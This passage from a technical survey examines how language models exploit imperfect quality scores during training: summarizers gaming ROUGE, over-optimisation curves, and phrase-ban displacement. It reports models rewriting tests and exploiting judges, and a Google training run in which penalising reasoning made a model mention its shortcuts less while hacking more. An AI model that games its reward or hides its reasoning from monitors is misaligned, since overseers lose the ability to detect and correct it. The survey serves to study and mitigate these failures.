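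Adversarial failure requires someone whose aims differ from those of the people using the score. If a search engine demoted pages that contained listed phrases, the owner of a content farm could use a synonym program to replace them. Manheim and Garrabrant cite a story, possibly a legend, that when British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to kill. A language model in training could in principle exploit its score in a similar way. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that their measurements might not hold for stronger ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys behavior that ranges from padding answers to exploiting a judge's biases and rewriting the tests that check a program.

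### Summarizers trained on an overlap score

Researchers encountered this problem in automatic summarization long before anyone scored slop. ROUGE metrics compare a machine's summary with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts the words they share, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) compared three models that summarized news articles: one trained to imitate reference summaries, one trained with ROUGE-L as its reward, and one trained on a mixture of the two objectives. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

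| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward produced the highest ROUGE score and by far the least readable summaries, which often trailed off into fragments. One summary of a motor race contained the passage "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the imitation model's summary of the same article. A fragment can get credit for every word it shares with the reference, and ROUGE doesn't penalize unfinished sentences. When the researchers tried ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

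The mixed objective did better than imitation alone on all three measures, so the flawed score was still useful. Imitation kept the sentences complete while the reward improved their content. A developer could likewise use a slop score as one part of an objective that also trains the model to imitate good prose.

In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019), training on ROUGE-L raised ROUGE but lowered scores based on whether a program could answer questions from the summary. Adding those question-based scores to the reward improved both kinds of measure. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) trained a summarizer with a reward learned from human ratings. The summarizer scored lower on ROUGE than most other recent systems, but people rated its summaries significantly higher than those of two strong competitors.

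*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) showed that a metric can also stop working because the model has improved. ROUGE agreed with human labelers about 57% of the time when comparing pairs of summaries from models trained by imitation. For summaries from a better model, trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Similarly, a list of stock phrases might separate bad drafts from decent ones but be useless for choosing between two decent ones.

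Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n to select summaries by ROUGE and by reward models trained on human choices. As n grew, human preference for the ROUGE selections peaked sooner and at a much lower level than for the reward models' selections. They also trained several policies against an early reward model, letting some move further from the starting model than others, and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. The summaries improved when a policy moved a little from the starting model but got worse when it moved further, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to what people preferred.

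### The curve and its formulas

Each point on a curve like that requires fresh human comparisons. To get many points without collecting them, Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to pick the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those choices. Then they selected responses, or trained a model to produce them, using only a proxy's scores, and scored the results with the gold model.

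They measured how hard they had pushed by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. With quality set to zero at the start, the gold score followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. Roughly, α is the rate at which quality improves at first, and β determines how soon the improvement turns into a loss. Gao and colleagues link α to regressional failure, which makes quality rise more slowly than the score, and β mostly to extremal failure, which makes quality fall. They based the best-of-n formula on results from up to 1,000 drafts per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

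For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on the number of drafts. Rank all the texts that the model might write by their proxy score, and let u be a text's position from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A random draft is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of n drafts has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1 as n grows. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning drafts gives

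$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula assumes that no two texts have the same score. Counting stock phrases gives many texts the same score, so selecting by that count changes the output less than the formula suggests.

An example with invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25, shows how the curve behaves:

| Drafts per prompt | KL (nats) | d | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
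| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Six drafts capture three-quarters of the possible gain. Going from 147 drafts to 22,000 takes about 150 times as much compute and loses a quarter of that gain. With these constants, a developer who picks the best of 16 drafts has little to worry about. If the proxy were worse, with a β of 0.5, quality would peak at only 0.5, at about six drafts.

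In reinforcement learning, quality peaks where log d = α/β − 1. The constants differ from those for best-of-n, and the same distance means something different. Best-of-n only picks among texts sampled from the starting model, while reinforcement learning changes the model step by step and uses far more KL for the same gain. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against comparing the two methods by KL. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked more alike.

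Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing, whatever their size. A larger policy wrote better to begin with and gained less from optimizing against the proxy, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL. The gold model also differs from what people want, as the proxy differs from the gold model, but the experiment cannot measure by how much.

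### The same curve in later work

Direct preference optimisation and its relatives train the policy on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. In runs that allowed a lot of movement, quality often peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

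The smallest model got worse soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline with one of the three methods. Because such training tends to make answers longer, Rafailov and colleagues also corrected for length. This changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so the models had exploited other weaknesses too.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n drafts, to an auction in which the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most. They prove that, for best-of-n and similar methods, expected true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer who finds a peak therefore doesn't need to search for a higher one with stronger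 selection.

Even a small error in a slop metric can make selecting by it worse than not selecting at all. Suppose, as an invented example, that a metric ranks drafts correctly, except that the 5% with the best scores are nearly empty and have quality 0. Every other draft has a quality equal to its position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single random draft then has an average quality of 0.45. Picking the best-scoring of four drafts raises the average to 0.62, the highest for any number of drafts. Picking from 16 lowers it to 0.39, because more than half the time at least one of the 16 is nearly empty and gets selected. Khalaf and colleagues tested a less drastic version on 60,000 real responses to one prompt, with a proxy that was misleading only in its top 5%. With about 50 or more drafts, a tuned, gentler selection rule gave about 10% more true reward than always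 picking the top-scoring draft (best-of-n).

How far a developer can safely push depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a September 2026 revision of Gao's laws, bring in the number of human comparisons, M, used to train the proxy. With K for the KL allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

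Once K exceeds about log M, moving further brings no gain and may lower quality. The KL limit should therefore grow slowly, with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M only from about 2.5 to 3.6.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula accounted for between 95% and 99% of the variation in peak quality. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well, but growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted much worse. But they used a gold model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. Even so, the results suggest that buying somewhat more data is unlikely to be enough to fix a weak proxy.

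### When the score is a penalty that stops at zero

In these experiments, the reward model's score could always go a little higher, so there was always a reason to optimize further. Many slop metrics, by contrast, are penalties that stop at zero. If the reward subtracts one point for each listed phrase, a draft with none of them already has the highest possible score.

Once every draft in a group scores zero on the slop metric, the rewards are all equal and the group no longer changes the policy. Similarly, the update that Paulus and colleagues used compared a randomly drawn summary with the model's most probable one and did nothing if their scores were equal. Best-of-n can only choose arbitrarily among drafts that tie at zero. The floor at zero does help by removing the pressure toward ever stranger text that causes extremal failure.

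A score of zero doesn't show how the policy avoided the listed phrases. An empty reply contains none, and a two-line story can avoid them more easily than a two-page one. Wang and colleagues describe a reward as a compression that maps many different outputs to the same number. A phrase counter is an extreme case, because it gives an empty reply the same perfect score as a good paragraph with no listed phrases.

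Qualities that the metric ignores may also drift after the score reaches zero. If the developer has combined the penalty with another reward, such as one for following instructions, most updates now depend on that reward. That reward may be higher for dull prose that contains no listed phrases, and the penalty can't counteract this.

Even a rare listed phrase can also have a large effect if the update divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 15 of 16 drafts are clean and one contains a single listed phrase. The division changes that draft's advantage from −0.94 to −3.9, the same value it would have with ten listed phrases. These effects follow from the arithmetic of the update, but how far the prose drifts in practice will depend on the other rewards and on how long training continues.

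### What the general remedies achieve

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used one to keep the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model had learned from, and to discourage the policy from producing only one kind of output. But in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty gave no measurable improvement in quality at any given KL distance from the initial policy. It only made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping training early would. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

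A KL limit could fail altogether if the proxy makes extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the errors have a heavy tail, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no better than the starting model. When the errors are light-tailed, true quality keeps rising as the penalty is relaxed. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, though they expect that future sources of reward may not be. A slop penalty that stops at zero can't produce arbitrarily high rewards, so this danger applies more to open-ended rewards, such as points for each unusual word.

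If a KL penalty acts like early stopping, a developer could stop early instead, provided there is some way to know when. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) treats the proxy and the true reward as two directions and assumes a known upper limit on the angle between them. It then derives a stopping point before which true reward provably doesn't fall. Because this guarantee covers the worst true reward compatible with the limit, it can end training too early. For most of the other possible true rewards, further training would have helped. Nobody has such a limit for a slop metric and readers' judgments of quality, so the proof is hard to apply to prose.

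Khalaf and colleagues choose the stopping point from data instead. They collect true scores for a sample of drafts and estimate the average true quality q(u) of drafts at each position u in the proxy's ranking. They then find the n that maximizes

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

In the invented example with the worthless 5%, this calculation would give four drafts. For slop, the true scores would have to come from readers or from a slower, more trusted judge. The developer would need to collect them only once for each combination of model and metric.

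Another remedy is to use several reward models and distrust any score on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models on the same data from different random starting points. To combine the scores, they compared using the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose three models give one draft 8, 7 and 2, and another draft 6, 6 and 5. Both drafts have a mean of 5.7. The lowest scores are 2 and 5, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives 2.2 and 5.6, so the second draft ranks higher under both cautious rules.

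In best-of-n, Coste and colleagues saw no decline in quality with either cautious rule at up to 12,500 drafts, even after mislabelling a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate human disagreement. With those noisy labels, quality did decline under the plain mean. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which also limited how much quality improved.

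An ensemble offers no protection against errors that all its members share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles beat single reward models, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs, but that some reward hacking persisted where all the members made similar mistakes. Five slop metrics based on lists of stock phrases would have the same weakness, because an empty reply would get a perfect score on all five.

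A developer can also use trusted samples to learn how much weight to give each score. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* describes a method that favors drafts with a high weighted sum of scores. A score can come from a reward model or be the probability that a language model assigns to the text. The researchers fitted the weights on 200 questions with known answers. A weight can be negative, which makes a score that is usually wrong useful as evidence.

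The tests used multiple-choice questions about pictures and school mathematics problems. In mathematics, the weighted combination usually did better than best-of-n with any single score and improved more steadily as the number of drafts grew. It helped little when the strongest of the four models wrote the drafts. These tasks have correct answers, so 200 trusted scores are easy to obtain. For prose, 200 reader judgments would be much noisier, and weights fitted to one group of readers might not suit another.

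The remaining option is to renew the proxy during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model k times on fresh labels for the current policy's outputs would raise the final quality by βd log k. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes, without testing, that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Retraining would reduce the decline that β describes, but not the loss from ordinary noise, and the formula must stop holding when the rounds become very short.

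### How to recognize reward hacking

The clearest sign of reward hacking is a training score that rises while an independent measure of quality falls. That measure was the gold model's score in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, and a separate writing benchmark in the story-writing run that produced stories full of "galactic".

A fall in the independent score is stronger evidence of declining quality than a widening gap between that score and the proxy. Noise alone makes the proxy rise faster than quality, so a developer who stopped at the first sign of a gap would give up real improvement. The developer can find where the independent score starts to fall by saving copies of the policy at several distances from the starting policy and having readers compare their texts.

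Ordinary training statistics are a poor guide to writing quality. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between writing quality and either how well a model could tell chosen texts from rejected ones or how low its training loss had fallen.

The second measure also has to be independent of the first. Eisenstein and colleagues found that pursuing one reward model's score did not necessarily raise the score from another model trained on the same data, so even a similar reward model can expose some hacking. It will not reveal faults that neither model penalizes. A second list of stock phrases drawn from the same model's output would be a weak check on the first, and neither list would detect that the stories had become dull. If the developer uses the independent score to choose among many saved copies of the model, the choice will partly reflect luck on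 that score, so the final comparison needs readers who had no part in the choice.

If the slop penalty cannot fall below zero, the slop score reaches its best value and stays there, and the run appears to have succeeded. Any later decline in quality will show up only in readers' independent judgments, so the developer has to keep collecting them after the score stops changing.

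## Penalising listed words, phrases and names

A list of overused words and phrases is the easiest slop metric to feed back to a model, because a program only has to search for matches. A careful developer can remove most of the matches without obviously damaging the prose. But the model has to write something in their place, and it may begin to overuse a word that isn't on the list. Displacement is the replacement of a suppressed habit with one that the metric doesn't count.

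### Backing up and drawing again

Paech and colleagues automated the whole process in their Antislop framework. The software lists a model's most overused patterns, suppresses them while the model writes, and then uses the corrections to train the model. They tested it with lists of 1,000 to 8,000 patterns.

When the Antislop sampler backs up to the start of a listed phrase, it lowers the first token's probability by a set factor:

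$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

The developer sets the ban strength, s, between 0 and 1. At 0.2, the token becomes 100 times less probable, and at 1 it becomes ten billion times less probable, which is effectively a complete ban. Before drawing again, the sampler applies a filter called min-p, which discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. This keeps the replacement from being nonsense.

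Suppose "tapestry" is on the list and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. A ban strength of 0.2 lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is only about 5% as probable as that, so a filter set at 10% discards it and the sampler draws "Tapestry" again. The sampler then ignores that occurrence to avoid a loop. With a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of listed patterns from ordinary stories but still allowed a phrase when the prompt required it.

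A developer can also list sentence patterns, written as regular expressions (a notation for searching text). In one test, the sampler eliminated "not X, but Y" from the output of Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

Backing up is slow because the model has to rewrite a passage each time, sometimes hundreds of times in one text. With 1,000 listed patterns, the sampler cut the amount of text produced per second by 69%. With 8,000, it cut it by 96%, so a text took about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues regard these as worst cases, because few users need such long lists and the software used in these tests checked the text only after generating a chunk of it.

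### Training on one token at a time

A developer can avoid this extra computation for every text by training the model not to begin the listed phrases. Final token preference optimisation (FTPO) uses the sampler's corrections as training data. Each time the sampler backs up, it records the text so far, the token that began the listed phrase (rejected) and the alternatives that passed the min-p filter (chosen), so nobody has to mark examples by hand.

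The training adjusts the model's logits, the raw scores that it gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. Let Δ_c be the logit of a chosen token c minus the logit of the rejected token. FTPO tries to raise this gap to a margin m by minimizing

$$L_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c\,\log\left(1+e^{\,m-\Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_{c} w_c}$$

The weight w_c is (m − Δ_c)/m, limited to the range from 0 to 1. With a margin of 2, a chosen token that trails the rejected one by 1 has a weight of 1. If it leads by 1, its weight is 0.5, and if it leads by 2, its weight is 0 and it no longer affects the training. Two other terms keep the model near its starting point. One penalizes movement in the chosen and rejected tokens only when it exceeds an allowance, and the other penalizes any movement in the rest of the vocabulary.

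These restraints were essential. With the default settings, one version of gemma-3-12b lost 85% of its listed patterns and kept its writing score of 68 out of 100. When the researchers removed the cut-off at the margin, suppression rose to 98% but the writing score fell to 20. When they instead tied the chosen and rejected tokens more tightly to their starting values, the writing score was 70 but suppression was only 56%.

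Paech and colleagues then compared FTPO with ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO), using the same preference data. The results for gemma-3-12b are below. Higher is better in every column after the list size. Diversity measures how varied the vocabulary is and starts at 100.

| Training | List size | Listed patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
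| None | – | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

DPO removed fewer listed patterns than FTPO and harmed the writing far more, especially in stories of about 30,000 tokens, where repetition can build up. DPO has no margin at which it stops, so training keeps pushing the chosen and rejected logits apart. Its writing quality fell sharply once the model ranked about 40% of the training pairs correctly, while FTPO could approach 100% with little damage. Strengthening DPO's built-in constraint protected the prose but made it less effective at suppressing the listed patterns.

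Banning the first token of every listed phrase was even worse. With 8,000 patterns, it lowered writing quality to 28 and made the text repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. The sampler removed every listed pattern and scored slightly above the untrained model. FTPO gave similar results on Mistral-Small, where it removed 89% of the patterns, but Llama-3.3-70B was more easily damaged. The researchers trained only its output layer and removed 66% of the patterns.

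No human readers took part in these tests. GPT-5 scored writing quality on criteria covering formatting, coherence and repetition, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the long stories. GPT-5 had recognized only a small share of the texts that professional copy-editors called slop. The scores are therefore stronger evidence that FTPO didn't damage the prose than that people would enjoy it more. The suppression figures also cover only the listed patterns, so they can't show whether other overused patterns replaced them.

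### Where the repetition goes after a ban

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, looked for such replacements among characters' names, which are easy to count. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, each based on the same five pictograms. In one condition, they listed the model's 20 most frequent names in the prompt and told the model not to use them.

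To measure repetition without relying on a list, they calculated the probability that two characters drawn at random share a name. If N characters have names, and name i appears c_i times, the collision probability is

$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

They then split this total into collisions on known names and collisions on emergent names. A name is known if at least 2% of the characters in the model's ordinary stories have it, and emergent otherwise. The split shows whether a ban has removed repetition or shifted it to other names.

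In this invented example, the sample has ten characters, and the model's only known names are "Elara" and "Elias", identified beforehand from a larger set of its ordinary stories.

| | Names | Known | Emergent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | Elara ×4, Elias ×2, Tom, Ruth, Omar, Nadia | 14/90 = 15.6% | 0% | 15.6% |
| After the ban | Hemlock ×3, Wren ×2, Tom, Ruth, Omar, Nadia, Ines | 0% | 8/90 = 8.9% | 8.9% |

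Before the ban, the four Elaras contribute 4 × 3 = 12 to the numerator and the two Eliases contribute 2 × 1 = 2. Afterwards, Hemlock contributes 6 and Wren 2, so the total falls only from 14 to 8 and more than half of the repetition remains. A metric that counted only the banned names would fall from six characters in ten to none, making the ban look completely successful.

The real bans did better than this example but followed the same pattern. Averaged over 19 models, the known part of the collision probability fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, while the emergent part rose from 0.2% to 1.4%. Total collisions fell by more than three-quarters, and the most common name's share of characters fell from 21% to 8%, but almost nine-tenths of the remaining repetition came from new names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this shift to new names the balloon effect. Their claim that the new names concentrate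 just as heavily as the old ones is too strong on average, given how far both measures fell.

Some models overused the replacement name as much as the original. Ministral 3 14B used "Elias" 30 times before the ban and "Veyra" 42 times after it. Llama 3.3 70B, which the averages leave out, had given characters proper names in only 12% of its stories. When the prompt listed names to avoid, it began naming characters freely and produced 78 called Zorvath and 73 called Zephyrine in about 200 stories. The ban thus created repetition that the model had hardly shown before, raising its collision probability from 2.8% to 8.1%.

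The new names were often invented. The researchers checked them against civil registries of real people's names. After the ban, the share of characters with a registered name fell by more than half in English, Spanish and German, and by almost half in French. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help either. It slightly increased collisions in 13 of the 20 models, although the average change could easily be due to chance.

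Training a ban into the model doesn't necessarily prevent displacement. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma 3 27B trained with FTPO and report that new names became more common as the listed ones declined. The trained model's collision probability was 4.4%, about half the ordinary model's 9.1%. Some of the remaining repetition wasn't displacement, because "Tiber" was the most common name in both versions, with 68 uses in the ordinary model and 47 in the trained one.

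### Drafting names and keeping count

A fixed list can't respond to a name that becomes common only after the ban. The method that Mozo Quesada and colleagues propose, speculative naming, keeps a running count instead:

1. The model writes a story with placeholders where the characters' names should go.
2. It proposes five sets of names and states a probability for each set.
3. A program scores every name by its share of characters in the model's ordinary stories or in the stories written so far, whichever is higher.
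4. The program selects a set, fills in the placeholders and adds the names to its count.

If set i has a stated probability p̂_i, and the scores of its names add up to s_i, the program selects it with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\hat p_i\,e^{-\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j \hat p_j\,e^{-\lambda s_j}}$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Take an invented case with only two sets and λ = 10. The model gives a set containing "Elara" a probability of 0.6, and its total score is 0.20. The other set has a probability of 0.4 and a score of 0.02. The penalty reduces the chance of selecting the Elara set from 60% to about 20%. If "Hemlock" then started to spread through the stories, its score would rise and the same formula would hold it back, although nobody had put it on a list.

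A strict version rejects any set containing a name with a score of 2% or more, then takes the most probable set that is left. This version reduced the collision probability from 7.3% to 0.4%, a cut of 95%. Asking for several sets with no penalty already achieved a cut of 89%, but it left the favorite names in place. In a run of 209 stories by Qwen 3.5 9B, "Elara" remained the most common name throughout, with 9% to 12% of the characters. With the running count, the most common name was instead "Kaelen", at 4% to 6%.

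The strict rule eliminates known names by design, so the emergent part is the better test. Under the strict rule it was 0.36%, well below the 1.4% under the fixed ban but slightly above its level in ordinary stories. The shares of characters with registered names, shown below, also stayed much closer to those in ordinary stories.

| Language | Ordinary prompt | Ban on 20 names | Strict speculative naming |
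|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52% | 20% | 44% |
| Spanish | 65% | 27% | 54% |
| French | 76% | 41% | 69% |
| German | 43% | 9% | 42% |

The 95% figure depends partly on how the researchers counted names. They treated full names as distinct, so "Kaelen Voss", "Kaelen Thorne" and "Kaelen Vane" did not count as collisions. Under speculative naming, about 40% of names had two parts, compared with 3% to 5% in ordinary stories. Counting only first names raises the strict version's collision probability to 1.0%, which is still a large improvement on 7.3% but hardly better than the 1.1% achieved by a second model that reviewed the names and requested changes. The stories also developed a new habit that the collision probability doesn't measure, repeating a character's full name at nearly every mention where a human author would switch between first name, full name and pronoun.

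It is unclear whether readers would notice the improvement. Three people, including the study's first author, compared 44 pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. They found the strict version's names more natural than those in ordinary stories in six of the eight comparisons that produced a majority choice, with four ties. But they judged the ordinary stories more creative in seven of ten. Neither result is statistically significant. Speculative naming used 3.3 times as many tokens per story as the ordinary prompt.

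### Phrases are harder to replace than names

A program can replace the name "Elara" with "Nadia" without changing the rest of the sentence, but replacing "a shimmer of light" may mean rewriting the sentence around it, which gives the model more chances to make the prose worse. Mozo Quesada and colleagues predict that a ban on "shimmer" would lead to more uses of "glimmer", but they have not tested this.

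They measured how often sentences began with the same four words. The general instruction to avoid clichés left most of this repetition in place, and in one case it raised the share of the most common opening from 32.5% to 53.8%. The version of Gemma trained with FTPO repeated its English openings about half as much as ordinary Gemma but used its most common Spanish opening as often as before.

Changing the names, for example from Elara to Nadia, had little effect on the rest of the story. Vocabulary was almost equally varied under every strategy. When the researchers removed the pictograms from the prompts, the stories became more alike whatever the characters were called, and the share of near-duplicates rose from 38% to 71%.

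The strict rule also pushes repetition below its natural level. Human authors reuse common names, so two characters called Maria in 200 Spanish stories are hardly a fault. Mozo Quesada and colleagues suggest penalizing names only when they exceed the human rate. Excessive penalties matter more for figures of speech that good writers use deliberately.

### "Not X but Y", and why zero is the wrong target

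*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) studies sentences such as "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." These are examples of epanorthosis, an ancient figure of speech in which speakers correct what they have just said to strengthen, soften or withdraw it. Cicero used it against the conspirator Catiline: "Yet this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate."

Boggia counted the "not X but Y" family of constructions in English texts by people and by three sizes of Anthropic's Claude model, which were given neutral prompts that didn't mention the construction. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

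| Genre | Human | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |

In speeches, the models used the figure more than twice as often as people did, but in informal answers they used it much less often. A penalty applied equally to every genre would therefore reduce it even in genres where the models already use it less than people do. The evidence for these differences is weak. Only the results for speeches and informal answers were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and neither would be after correcting for the seven genres tested. The human speeches also come from speakers such as Jefferson and Lincoln, whose style may explain part of the gap.

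The human rates are doubtful because the detector looks for words such as "not" and "but" and can mistake an ordinary contrast for a rhetorical correction. When Boggia and a second annotator checked an Italian version by hand, 82% of its matches in machine text were genuine, but only 17% of those in human text were. Most of the human matches were ordinary contrasts. If the English detector made errors at the same rates, the adjusted figures for informal answers would be about 1.4 for people and 1.1 for models, and the models' apparent underuse would nearly disappear. In speeches, the gap would grow to about elevenfold. This adjustment is only illustrative because it ignores corrections that the detector missed.

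Boggia tried several ways to reduce the figure in Italian. The numbers below, again per 10,000 words, can be compared only within a row, because the baselines come from different models and samples.

| Intervention | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, argument | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| One-line instruction, promotional text | 32.3 | 16.8 |
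| Best of six drafts | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewriting the draft | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| DPO on preference pairs | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| Fine-tuning on plain responses | 75.4 | 1.7 |

The instruction to write affirmatively, with examples of the phrasing to avoid, worked much better than the vague request for fewer clichéd names, perhaps because it was so specific. Generating six drafts and keeping the one with the fewest uses of that phrasing removed about two-thirds of them. Asking the model to rewrite the finished draft affirmatively removed them all.

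DPO on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain versions taught a small open model to rank the training pairs correctly, but made its writing slightly less plain. Fine-tuning the model to imitate 797 plain responses worked. The changes from fine-tuning are stored in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to the model and turn up or down.

The adapter's strength could be adjusted to aim for the human rate. In argumentative prose, the model used the figure 51.3 times per 10,000 words with the adapter off, 12.3 times at three-quarters strength and never at full strength. The human rate was about 12, but it came from a single author, the eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria. In speeches, the figure disappeared by half strength, while in promotional text its rate rose from 68.5 to 96.0 at one-quarter strength before falling. Each of these numbers comes from only 12 texts,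 but they suggest that one setting won't suit every genre.

Aiming for zero would remove useful sentences. "The train leaves not from platform 2 but from platform 9" helps a passenger who is standing on platform 2. Boggia therefore proposes an index that divides the rate in a text or collection by the human rate for the same genre:

$$EI_g = \frac{D_g}{H_g}$$

A value of 1 means the model uses the figure as often as people do. A penalty based on the distance from 1 would discourage both overuse and underuse, which a simple count of listed phrases can't do.

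Such a penalty would be hard to apply to a single draft. At 12 uses per 10,000 words, a 500-word essay contains 0.6 on average, so many good essays contain none and some contain two. A developer would have to measure the rate over a large batch of drafts. Even then, a model could match the human rate exactly using only clichés such as "a journey of transformation". Boggia therefore recommends that human readers check whether the figure of speech suits its context, but the experiments did not include such a check or test whether the plainer versions kept their meaning.

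### When the words disappear but the behavior remains

A training accident at Google shows displacement in a more serious setting. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts (a form of reward hacking) to this written reasoning.

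Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

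This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and the model still mentioned most of its hacks at the end. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The comparison with prose is imperfect, because a repeated name or phrase is part of what annoys readers, so removing it does some good, whereas the words in the reasoning were only evidence of the hacks. But in both cases, training against the words makes them less useful as a warning. A developer who has trained a model to avoid a list of phrases can no longer use that list to judge how repetitive the model is, and needs a measure that works without one, such as the collision probability.

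## Detectors of machine-written text as a reward

A detector estimates whether a machine wrote a text. It uses the whole text instead of a fixed list of phrases, so it can pick up habits that nobody has thought to list. But developers train detectors to tell human writing from machine writing, so rewarding a model for looking human improves its prose only if human-looking prose also reads better.

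### What the score means

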